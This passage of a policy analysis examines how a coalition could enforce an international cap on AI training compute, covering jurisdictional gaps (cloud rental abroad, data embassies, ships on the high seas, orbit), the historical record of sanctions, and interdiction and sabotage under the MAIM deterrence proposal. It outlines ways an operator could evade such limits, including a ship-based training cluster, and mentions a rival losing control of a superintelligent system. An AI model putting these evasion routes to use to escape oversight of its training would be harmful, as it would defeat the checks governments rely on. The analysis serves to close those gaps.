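Other governments have long objected to this kind of law. In June 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment made under American licences. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and that international law gives a state no authority over people abroad just because they use its technology. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver its compressors. The United States punished the subsidiary but lifted the pipeline sanctions that November.

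Some governments have passed blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign laws. The European Union's statute dates from 1996 and covers American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It does not list the American chip controls, so the EU would have to amend it before European companies could invoke it against those controls. China adopted broader rules in 2021. Its government can prohibit compliance with foreign measures it considers unjustified, and Chinese companies can sue companies that comply anyway for the resulting losses. Under these rules, a Malaysian data centre operator with offices in China might face an American penalty if it serves a Chinese customer and a Chinese lawsuit if it refuses.

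This conflict would be easier to resolve inside a compute agreement than under the present controls. If China had accepted the cap, a data centre operator that refused a forbidden job would be applying a rule Beijing had agreed to. The parties could also promise not to use their blocking statutes against measures that enforce the cap. Neither step would satisfy a government outside the agreement, which could reasonably object that the presence of an American component shouldn't give anyone authority over its data centres.

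### When the host state does not act

A state's police can't operate in another country without permission, however far its laws reach. The Megaspeed case shows how much enforcement depends on the host country. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, while American agents and Singaporean police jointly inspected the company and interviewed a Chinese businesswoman connected with it. According to The Korea Times, Singapore has investigated whether servers sent to Malaysia went on to another destination, contrary to the company's declaration, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips were re-exported.

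Both hosts cooperated, but the inquiry has already lasted more than two years. Washington was also slow. A government that can enforce a rule may still decide that something else matters more. Trump suggested in November 2026 that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

Some host countries lack the information they need to act. Malaysia has required a permit for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, and its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Coalition members could help poorer hosts collect such records and train inspectors to read them. Such help would achieve little where the government itself was protecting a data centre.

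States usually get evidence from abroad through mutual legal assistance, in which one state's authorities ask another's to search a building, question a witness or obtain records. A 2013 review for President Barack Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. Many states will refuse to search a property unless the suspected act is a crime under their own law. Article IX of the MIRI draft would require each member to penalise restricted research. If the coalition extended this to forbidden training runs, no member could refuse on that ground. The coalition would still need an emergency procedure that worked within hours.

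American investigators can sometimes avoid the delay. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, they can get a court order requiring a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data it stores abroad. The law applies to the big American cloud companies, but European privacy law restricts transfers in response to foreign orders not based on an international agreement. Chinese law forbids companies to give foreign police or courts data stored in China unless the government approves.

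### Data centres under another state's protection

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that a host state protects from its own authorities on another government's behalf. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty, so that its state records would survive an invasion or a cyberattack at home. Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's permission. Monaco made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg in 2021.

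These sites hold backup copies of government records and do not threaten a compute cap, but much larger ones may follow. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law, the Global AI Hub Law, that would let foreign governments, and companies under agreements with them, run data centres in the kingdom under foreign law. The name suggests that the government had large AI facilities in mind.

Inspectors could find nobody to admit them to such a site. Article X of the MIRI draft requires the nation where a site is located to grant access within 24 hours. For a data embassy, that nation is the host, which has promised not to enter. The state that controls the servers may say that the request should have gone to the host. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because its inspections extend to "any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of a member.

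If both states were parties, they could waive the site's immunity for coalition inspections. A simpler rule would forbid members from granting immunity to any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. If the protected government was outside the agreement, the host would have to break its promise either to that government or to the coalition, so it would need to renegotiate existing arrangements before joining.

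### Ships on the high seas

A ship on the high seas is generally under the exclusive jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a foreign warship board it on only a few grounds, such as suspected piracy or slave trading, and AI training isn't one of them. Owners can also choose a flag with little connection to their business. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant shipping by capacity.

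Existing and planned floating data centres pose a smaller problem because they stay near land, and a coastal state has full authority over a vessel moored in its port. An American company, Nautilus, opened one on a barge in Stockton, California, in 2021, and the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines plans another for 2027. Nobody is known to run a large AI data centre on the high seas.

Training a model on a ship would be expensive but probably feasible. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts, which a ship's diesel generators could supply by burning roughly 50 tonnes of fuel a day. The cluster could pass 10^24 FLOP after 2.3 days at sea, using about 110 tonnes of fuel, and 10^25 after 23 days, using about 1,100 tonnes, which a large cargo ship can carry. Seawater would cool the chips. The operators would need only a satellite link to control the training run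 and could carry the finished weights ashore on a disk.

Coalition members could punish anyone who sells chips, fuel or satellite links to a floating data centre. Britain used a similar law against pirate radio stations, which broadcast to it in the 1960s from ships outside its waters. In 1967 it made it a crime for its citizens to work for the stations, supply them or advertise on them, and most of the stations closed. The Law of the Sea convention later allowed states that receive such broadcasts to arrest the people responsible, even on a foreign ship. Coalition members could also agree in advance to let one another board their ships, but this would not cover a ship under a non-member's flag.

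### Computing in orbit

Satellites are easier to assign to a government. Under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities. An owner can't readily move a satellite to a more lenient registry the way a shipowner might, because only a state that took part in the launch can register it.

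The first experiments with computing in orbit were tiny. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 in November 2025. That chip alone would take about 63 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A group of 12 Chinese computing satellites launched in May 2025 had less computing power in total than ten H100s. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for orbital data centres. Even a small part of that plan could exceed the proposed thresholds if the satellites could exchange data fast enough to train a model together.

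Inspectors couldn't visit an orbital cluster. The MIRI draft requires declared facilities to be open to physical inspection, and suggests that inspectors should be able to reach them within 12 hours from an international airport. Members could treat this requirement as a ban on large orbital clusters. Alternatively, they could inspect satellites before launch, require chips that report how they are being used, and put monitors in the ground stations that control the satellites. All of these checks would depend on the state of registry or the states with ground stations, and a few spacefaring powers would have most of the control over them.

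### What better wording could close

An agreement could settle many disputes about responsibility in advance. The table shows the size of each gap in late 2026, a clause that would help, and the cooperation that clause would still require.

| Gap | Scale in late 2026 | Clause that would help | Cooperation still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental abroad | Large | Count each customer's use across all providers | Host states must collect and share the records |
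| Subsidiaries and shells | In use, total unknown | Treat customers under common control as one | States of incorporation must disclose the real owners |
| Data embassies | Small, for state records | No immunity for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Both governments must admit inspectors |
| Ships on the high seas | No known large site | Flag states answer for ships as for territory, and consent to boarding | Flag states outside the agreement must consent separately |
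| Orbit | Small tests | Inspection before launch and monitored ground stations | The state of registry must enforce the limits |

The easiest improvement would be to apply every duty in the draft to places and people under a member's "jurisdiction or control", wherever they are. This would cover ships, satellites and data embassies, and in the three-country case no member could claim that the violation happened somewhere else. Members would also have to agree who acts first. The state with the chips is the best choice because it can stop the run soonest. Meanwhile, the other two would preserve evidence and freeze the company's money.

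Treaties don't bind states that haven't joined, so no clause can make a host outside the agreement admit inspectors or cut the power. The MIRI draft encourages its members to help detect dangerous projects in such countries, but doesn't oblige them to. The United States has chosen to pressure countries that tolerate evasion. Besides import restrictions, BIS threatens them with tighter chip licensing and a lower standing in its export control system. These threats depend on a country wanting American chips and access to the American market, as Malaysia does, so they are weakest against a state that can do without both.

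## What the record of sanctions suggests

A government that can do without American chips may still need foreign banks, customers for its oil or parts for its factories. Economic sanctions exploit such dependence by restricting a target's trade, finance or travel. *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. Some of the cases discussed below concerned weapons programmes that governments valued highly. These are the best available guide to how a violator of a compute limit might respond, since none of the cases discussed concerned such a limit.

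### How sanctions work and whom they hit

Sanctions can deny a target something it needs, as when a chip embargo keeps a state from filling a data centre. They can also make a policy so expensive that the government gives it up, and the harm to one state may deter others. Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, makes a similar distinction between constraining and altering a state's behaviour in EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024).

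The distinction affects how to judge the results. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reserves the term "sanctions" for coercion and calls the denial of critical goods a strategic embargo. An embargo on chips could hold back a violator for years without changing its government's mind. Most of the research below examines whether the government gave way, which is a harder test.

Coalition members could freeze a state's central bank reserves, stop buying its exports and cut its banks off from foreign payments. They could freeze a company's accounts, forbid their own firms to deal with it and keep its products out of their markets. They could also freeze the assets of individuals, such as a laboratory's director, its investors or the minister who protects it, and refuse them visas. An engineer with savings in London has more to lose than one who lives and banks at home. If the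 coalition promised to lift sanctions on anyone who left the project, staff would have a reason to quit.

These measures bind only people and firms under the members' own laws. Secondary sanctions reach further by penalising third parties that trade with the target. A bank in Dubai, for instance, usually settles dollar payments through an account at an American bank. If the US government threatens to close that account, the Dubai bank must choose between the violator's business and its access to dollars, and most large banks will choose access to dollars. A coalition could put a similar choice to a cloud provider that hosted a forbidden run or a shipping company that carried smuggled chips.

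Governments depend on private companies to do much of the work of enforcing sanctions. According to IGCC's *Between Power and Promise*, an analysis from an American research institute, companies both enforce sanctions and suffer their side effects, so their cooperation is hard to predict. It gives the AI Diffusion Rule as an example of a measure that industry successfully lobbied to repeal.

### How often sanctions succeed

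The best-known estimate comes from Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), who studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000 in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. Some cases involved several targets, goals or phases, which brought the total to 204 observations. The researchers scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case could therefore count as a success if the goal was only partly achieved and sanctions made a modest contribution.

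By this standard 70 of the 204 attempts succeeded, or 34%. The last column below adds a rough comparison with compute.

| Goal of the sanctions | Successes | Success rate | Nearest compute case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 22 of 43 | 51% | Admitting inspectors to one site |
| Regime change or democratisation | 25 of 80 | 31% | None |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 of 19 | 21% | None |
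| Weakening a state's military potential | 9 of 29 | 31% | Holding back a military AI project |
| Other major policy change | 10 of 33 | 30% | Abandoning a national AI programme |

Sanctions worked more often against friends than enemies, succeeding in 46% of cases where relations had been cordial and 19% where they had been hostile. The success rate was 47% against democracies and 28% against autocracies, though the researchers' regressions gave only modest support to this difference. Excluding the extreme case of Iraq, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income, compared with 1.6% for failed ones.

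Pape thinks even these success rates are far too high. He re-examined the 40 successes that Hufbauer and his co-authors had claimed in an earlier edition, which covered 115 cases up to 1990. Pape accepted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation was more credible. Five cases passed. He attributed 18 of the others to force, including foreign-backed coups, and found no real concession in eight. Six were not sanctions by his definition, mostly because they were trade disputes, and three were impossible to decide.

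Much of the disagreement is about cases where the target faced several pressures at once. Britain and the UN imposed sanctions on white-ruled Rhodesia from 1965, and minority rule ended in 1979. The earlier edition counted this as a success, but Pape credits the guerrilla war. His test suits a coalition that wants to know whether sanctions could replace force. It may be too strict for one that would use sanctions alongside diplomacy and a chip embargo, because it doesn't count sanctions as a success if they helped but were not decisive.

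### What the figures miss about threats

Both counts start from sanctions that governments imposed or were about to impose, so they may miss the cases where the prospect of sanctions worked best. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that a government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede as soon as it is threatened. Most successes should therefore come before sanctions begin. Governments that let sanctions begin have usually decided that they can withstand them.

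Suppose 100 governments are tempted to break a compute limit. Seventy depend heavily on the coalition, and the threat of sanctions deters 63 of them. The other seven go ahead, along with the 30 that are less dependent. The coalition sanctions all 37 and stops six. The sanctions it imposes succeed only 16% of the time, but the policy as a whole has deterred or stopped 69 of the 100 governments. These invented numbers illustrate what researchers call a selection effect.

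Nooruddin (2002) modelled the decision to impose sanctions together with their success, and found statistical evidence that unmeasured factors which made sanctions more likely also made them less likely to work.

*Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a dataset that includes threats as well as imposed sanctions. In almost half of its cases with a threat, sanctions never followed, according to *The TIES Database*, a set of lecture notes from Game Theory 101. Some of the threats were bluffs, so that share doesn't show how often threats succeeded. Only about a quarter of the episodes concerned security, and a government that gives way over tariffs may not give way over a strategic weapon.

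*Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* (Walentek and colleagues, 2021) used the same data on economic costs and found that threats worked much better when sanctions would cost the target more. Threats also did better relative to imposed sanctions when there was less uncertainty between the two sides. This favours announcing penalties in advance, as the middle-power proposal would.

### Nuclear programmes that never started

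*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) applied the argument to nuclear weapons, using statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Miller found that sanctions have since deterred states from starting nuclear programmes if they depended on the United States for trade or security, but have failed to halt programmes already under way. The states that went ahead were inward-looking regimes with less to lose, so the sanctions imposed on them had a poor record. Nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile written when he finished his thesis.

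Pressure may stop even a programme that has already started, if the state depends enough on the country applying it. South Korea and Taiwan both held off building nuclear weapons under American pressure in the 1970s, at almost no measured economic cost. Pape nevertheless counts Taiwan as a failure, because it went on reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising not to. The United States did shut the Taiwanese programme down, but only in 1988, after more than a decade of pressure and with the help of information that a Taiwanese nuclear scientist had passed to the CIA.

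Sanctions may not fully explain the decline in new programmes. The main nuclear suppliers agreed on stricter export rules in the same years, so some governments may have lacked the means to build a bomb. Others relied on an American promise to defend them, so they had less need of a bomb.

Pakistan had a motive to defy the threat of sanctions, and it was lucky enough to escape them for most of the 1980s. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme, then waived the sanctions in 1981 because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. By the time the United States cut off aid again in 1990, Pakistan was already able to build a bomb. A coalition enforcing compute limits would be similarly tempted to waive sanctions whenever it wanted a violator's help with something else.

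### Iran, from slow pressure to a deal and back

The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006, after Iran refused to stop enriching uranium. They banned trade in nuclear and missile technology and froze the assets of listed people and companies. The Council tightened the sanctions three more times by 2010, but Iran kept enriching. The number of centrifuges it had installed rose from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 by late 2013.

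Secondary sanctions did much more economic damage. Under a 2010 American law, foreign banks could lose their American accounts if they did significant business with listed Iranian banks. In 2012 the United States extended this penalty to payments for Iranian oil, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. In 2013 Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek sanctions relief, and Iran signed an interim agreement that November. Under the full deal, reached in July 2015, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, and the time it would need to make enough uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

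The agreement with Iran came almost seven years after the first UN sanctions but less than two years after the toughest measures. This timing fits the advice of Hufbauer and colleagues to impose sanctions at full strength, since gradual pressure gives a target time to find new suppliers. The case fits less well with their 2007 view that American efforts to coerce allies through third-party sanctions had never worked. It also shows that sanctions may succeed only if those imposing them lower their demands. The Council had called for a halt to enrichment, but the deal allowed Iran to continue on a smaller scale. Israel was threatening air strikes during the same years, so by Pape's test the agreement can't be attributed to sanctions alone.

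The United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. European companies such as Total pulled out of Iran, even though their governments opposed the American decision. Iran's economy suffered badly, but in 2021 the country began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of this material. China bought most of Iran's remaining oil exports, often through small refineries with little American business to lose.

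The 2015 deal included an unusual provision, known as snapback, for restoring UN sanctions. If a participant reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, so Iran's supporters could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. China and Russia refused to recognise them. Iran had accepted no new limits when the United States and Israel attacked it again in February 2026.

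A compute agreement could copy this provision to get around the superpowers' vetoes in the MIRI draft. Penalties the members had agreed in advance would take effect unless both superpowers voted to stop them, though no voting rule would make an unwilling member enforce them.

### North Korea and its protectors

North Korea received its first UN sanctions in October 2006, days after its first nuclear test. It had tested five more bombs by September 2017. The Security Council responded in 2016 and 2017 with much broader sanctions, which banned most of the country's exports and limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. China enforced them for a time, and North Korean exports to China fell by almost 90% in 2018. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, paused his long-range missile tests and met Trump, but their talks broke down in February 2019 over how much sanctions relief to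 give in return for dismantling part of the nuclear programme. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

A target must also believe that complying will end the sanctions. CNAS (2019) argues that the United States has become unable to offer meaningful relief to countries that abandon nuclear programmes. Iraq dismantled its banned weapons after the Gulf War but remained under sanctions. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years, but the United States was slow to deliver what it had promised, and North Korea began enriching uranium in secret. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 in return for relief. In 2011, rebels with NATO air support overthrew its leader, and North Korea's government concluded that disarming had left Libya open to attack.

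Enforcement has weakened since Russia began buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had investigated breaches of the sanctions since 2009. The panel closed at the end of April, though the sanctions stayed in force. In October the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the panel. In its first report, in May 2025, the team found that Russia had sent North Korea more than a million barrels of refined oil in the previous year, more than twice what the sanctions allow.

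The new team can publish evidence without anyone's permission, but it has no UN mandate, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. If a great power closed a compute coalition's official monitoring body, the coalition could keep investigating in the same way, but it would have more trouble getting the violator's main trading partners to act on its findings.

### Russia's chips after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and other governments banned sales of advanced chips and many ordinary electronic parts to it. Most of the companies that designed these parts were based in the sanctioning countries. Russia's imports of these parts fell sharply in the spring and then recovered as traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates began supplying them. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that imports of goods Russia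 needed on the battlefield were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the invasion. Across all goods, Yalcin and colleagues found that sanctions had reduced Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by a statistically significant but relatively small amount.

Russia probably paid more for worse components, so the controls did some damage. Washington increased the pressure in December 2023 by threatening foreign banks that financed trade with Russia's arms industry. Several large Chinese banks delayed or refused payments, and Chinese exports of the most sensitive goods dropped in the following months. Some of the trade then moved to smaller banks and new intermediaries.

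AI hardware also reached Russia despite sanctions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August of that year for about $300 million. If each held eight chips as fast as an H100, the servers together could perform 10^24 FLOP in 2.6 days but would take about seven years to reach 10^27.

### How a compute violation would differ

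The clearest difference from these cases is that a training run can finish before sanctions usually take effect. In the data of Hufbauer and colleagues, successful episodes lasted an average of 4.4 years, and those that won a major policy change averaged 3.7. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform almost 6 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, nearly six times the highest proposed threshold. Sanctions imposed after training starts are therefore unlikely to stop the run. They are more likely to work if they are imposed during the year or two when a government is building its data centre, or threatened beforehand.

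The coalition has an advantage because a large AI project needs chips from a handful of companies. Russia, by contrast, could replace many of its lost components with similar ones from thousands of distributors, and Iran could sell its oil to anyone with a refinery. If the coalition controlled chip sales tightly, money alone would not be enough to get them. American investigators blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. At that price, the stolen money would cover about 48,000 chips, but North Korea would still have to find a seller.

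The losses a government would accept depend on what it expects to gain. Sanctions that achieved a major policy change cost the target an average of 5.5% of national income. A government that only wanted to profit from chatbots would be very unlikely to accept such a loss, but one that expected superintelligence to secure its survival might accept much more, as North Korea did for nuclear weapons.

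A great-power protector can undo much of the pressure of sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions episodes in which another major power helped the target averaged more than 13 years, compared with under six without such help. Among attempts at major policy change, targets had outside help in 35% of the failures and 10% of the successes. To protect an AI project, a great power would have to supply chips as well as oil and credit. If the United States and China both enforced the limits, Russia could support a violator's economy but would have few AI chips to spare. If China did not take part, it could offer the violator Huawei's chips as well as access to the Chinese market.

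The largest targets could also sanction the coalition. On 9 October 2025, less than two weeks after the United States extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. The trade truce that suspended the American rule also suspended these controls. If the United States were the target, it could cut coalition members' banks off from the dollar and threaten to withdraw its troops.

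Past sanctions offer little guidance on how well sanctions against the United States would work. In the median case Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the sanctioning side's economy was 105 times as large as the target's. They found that relative size made little difference to success, even where the ratio was ten or less. But the economies of all other countries combined are only about three times as large as the American economy, and few past targets could hurt the countries sanctioning them as badly as the United States could.

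### Which violators sanctions could stop

Sanctions are most likely to work against a private company in a country that trades heavily with the coalition. Its owners want to make money, and losing their banks, customers and cloud contracts would defeat that purpose. Secondary sanctions would also put pressure on the company's landlord and power supplier. They would work less well against a criminal group that had no legitimate business to lose.

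Sanctions could also deter a small or medium-sized state that depends on coalition members for trade or defence, if it knows the penalty before it commits to breaking the limits. Miller's evidence is stronger for deterring a programme than for stopping one already under way. Once a programme has begun, the coalition is most likely to succeed if it demands something limited, such as letting inspectors into one data centre. Sanctions with modest goals have worked about half the time, and an inspection could show whether stronger measures were needed.

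The prospect of sanctions may deter a government from starting a secret project, but sanctions have no other effect until someone discovers it. A hostile and isolated government would probably continue even after discovery. The coalition would then have to rely on its chip embargo, which smuggling makes much less dependable if the threshold is low.

Sanctions are least likely to stop the United States or China. Other countries could raise the cost of a superpower's programme, and a joint threat made early might strengthen the programme's domestic opponents. But once the superpower's leaders had decided that the programme's outcome would determine the balance of power, they could hold out and retaliate.

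## Seizure, sabotage and military force

If an embargo and sanctions both failed, a coalition could still try to stop a violator physically. The mildest option is to intercept chips in transit, usually with the consent of the state that controls the port or registered the ship. Sabotage and bombing carry far more risk. Governments have used both against nuclear programmes, with results ranging from lasting success to an expanded programme.

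### Stopping a shipment

In December 2002 a Spanish frigate stopped the *So San*, a freighter registered in Cambodia, in the Arabian Sea. The boarding party found 15 North Korean ballistic missiles under sacks of cement (Ahlström 2005, *The Proliferation Security Initiative*). The missiles were going to Yemen, an American partner. No law barred Yemen from buying them, so the United States let the ship go.

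Less than six months later, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), in which states cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, the initiative began with 11 states and had 105 by June 2018. Its members promise to use the legal powers they already have. The initiative gives them no new ones and has no secretariat.

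At sea, the power to search and seize depends mainly on the ship's flag state, the country where it is registered. The Proliferation Security Initiative's statement of principles calls for members to search suspect ships under their own flag and to "seriously consider" letting other members board them. The United States has sped up consent through agreements with the largest ship registries. Under its agreement with Liberia, for example, American forces may board a Liberian ship if Liberia has not answered their request within two hours.

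A state has more control over ships in its ports and can search them whatever flag they fly. A US State Department fact sheet, *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2003), adds that members should make suspect aircraft land for inspection and should not let smugglers transfer cargo at their ports and airfields.

It is unclear how much the initiative has achieved, and governments rarely discuss such cases in public. Robert Joseph, an American official, said in 2006 that it had helped to stop more than 30 shipments. His example was the October 2003 seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya on the ship *BBC China*. But the Arms Control Association reports that a former American official and officials from other participating governments denied that this was a PSI operation. The association's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* also notes that China, India and Pakistan, none of them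 participants, have questioned whether the interceptions are legal.

A coalition could use the same system of consent for AI chips, and if it included China, it would have one important sceptic on its side. But chips are harder to intercept than missiles because a crate of AI servers looks like ordinary trade. Customs officers would need a register of serial numbers to tell an approved shipment from a forbidden one.

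Chips are also light for their value. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers weighing about 160 tonnes in total, which two large cargo aircraft could carry. Airports and trading hubs such as Singapore and Dubai would therefore matter more to the coalition than warships.

Interception does not affect chips that have already arrived. A government that wants to give them up can let another country remove them, as Kazakhstan did in 1994 with about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which the United States flew out. If the government refuses, the coalition would have to send troops to capture a data centre and hold it while they removed the machines. That would amount to a small invasion, so most discussion of force is about disabling the chips where they are.

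### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the best-known proposal of this kind, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will hold back from a race to superintelligence because each can wreck the others' projects. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. MAIM involves no agreement to cap compute. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI company Scale AI when the paper was published.

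In their argument, a government sees a rival close to building a superintelligent system. The rival may lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and gain enough military power to dictate terms to everyone else. The government has reason to stop the project either way, and the rival knows this. A state that expects others to disable its project before completion has little reason to race for dominance.

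Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating actions a government could take, starting with spying and then secretly degrading a rival's training runs. Developers can't fully predict how a training run will turn out, so they might not notice the interference. Open cyberattacks would come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks on data centres are likely to be unnecessary.

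Hendrycks and colleagues propose three measures to keep the standoff stable. The powers would tell each other what each step on the escalation ladder would be, so that none mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Companies would build large data centres far from cities. Rivals would also accept inspections, so that they could tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only answers customers' questions. The paper presents MAIM as a description of the present situation as well as a plan, because it requires no treaty, only that governments recognise how vulnerable they are. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

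### Where critics think it would fail

MAIM requires a government to notice a project before it is finished, whereas nobody could overlook the nuclear attack that would trigger mutual assured destruction. A government might miss an important advance in algorithms that required no new building. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI companies are easy to spy on and that large data centres are visible from space. This is fairly convincing for today's biggest projects, which employ thousands of people and use as much power as a city, but it would be less convincing if better algorithms let a smaller project reach the same result.

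The red line is also vague. Under MAIM, a state can expect an attack if any rival believes that the state's project poses an unacceptable risk. One obvious sign of danger is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this would make a poor red line, because outsiders would struggle to detect it and might have too little time to act. Companies are more likely to automate their research gradually than to start on a particular day.

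Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence has never depended on perfectly clear lines and that rivals can make the lines clearer by talking to each other. Ambiguity can make a cautious government stay well short of the line, but it can also lead a government to attack a project whose owners thought they had not crossed it.

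Another objection is that states would spread their projects over many sites or bury them. An attacker with a 90% chance of disabling any one data centre would have only about a 35% chance of disabling all of ten separate sites, if each attempt were independent. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the cost of a project into the hundreds of billions of dollars. It would be difficult to cool and very hard to enlarge, and spies and hackers could still get in. Rivals could also sabotage it during the years of construction. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could bury a very large project in secret, but they apply less to a project spread over ten modest buildings.

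The most serious doubts concern escalation. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, pointed out that nuclear deterrence relied on a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a government to strike first, in peacetime, at something its rival is still building. That threat may be harder for a leader to carry out and for the rival to believe.

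Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, broke the argument into three steps in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025). For MAIM to restrain the United States, China would have to expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, and it would have to be willing to attack to prevent that. The United States would then have to back down instead of defending its project or retaliating. Each step is plausible, but if each had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all three holding would be only about a third.

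Defenders of MAIM can reply that a government that fears for its survival may attack a rival's project with or without the theory, and that agreed steps for escalation would make such an attack less likely to turn into a general war. This argument supports talks about the escalation ladder more than it supports relying on the threat of attack.

### How force under an agreement would differ

A coalition enforcing a compute limit might carry out the same acts, but the steps leading up to them would differ. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents destroying AI infrastructure as a treaty's last resort and illustrates it with the escalation ladder from *Superintelligence Strategy*.

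| | MAIM | The MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an attack | A rival's judgement that a project is too dangerous | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence in breach of the rules |
| Main source of information | Spying, with inspections if rivals agree to them | Declared chips, routine monitoring and inspections, backed by spying |
| Earlier steps | Private warnings and covert sabotage | Clarification, inspection and sanctions |
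| How an accused state can avoid attack | Persuade its rivals | Open the site, stop the run or surrender the chips |
| Response of other states | Unpredictable | Parties have agreed not to treat the attack as aggression |

Under the agreement, an accused government would know much better how to avoid an attack. It could admit inspectors, and it would know from the rules what they should find. The attacker would also have fewer enemies afterwards, though its legal authority to attack would remain doubtful.

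Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of a negotiated halt. They argue that militaries want the abilities a halt would forbid, and that some states would break their word without verification or the threat of force. The MIRI draft provides for both verification and the threat of force, which answers the second objection but can't answer the first. The two approaches overlap, because *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends verification, and even off-switches that rivals would control jointly.

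Against a state outside the agreement, the coalition would be in much the same position as a government relying on MAIM, because the target would have promised and declared nothing. But the coalition would still have a published limit to point to and the support of more governments.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines when states attacked nuclear facilities, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. Attacks were more likely when the two states had already fought each other, when the target was highly autocratic and when their foreign policies diverged. How threatened a government feels therefore depends on who is building the weapon. A coalition enforcing compute limits would probably show the same bias, and tolerate violations by a friendly state that would lead it to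 bomb an enemy.

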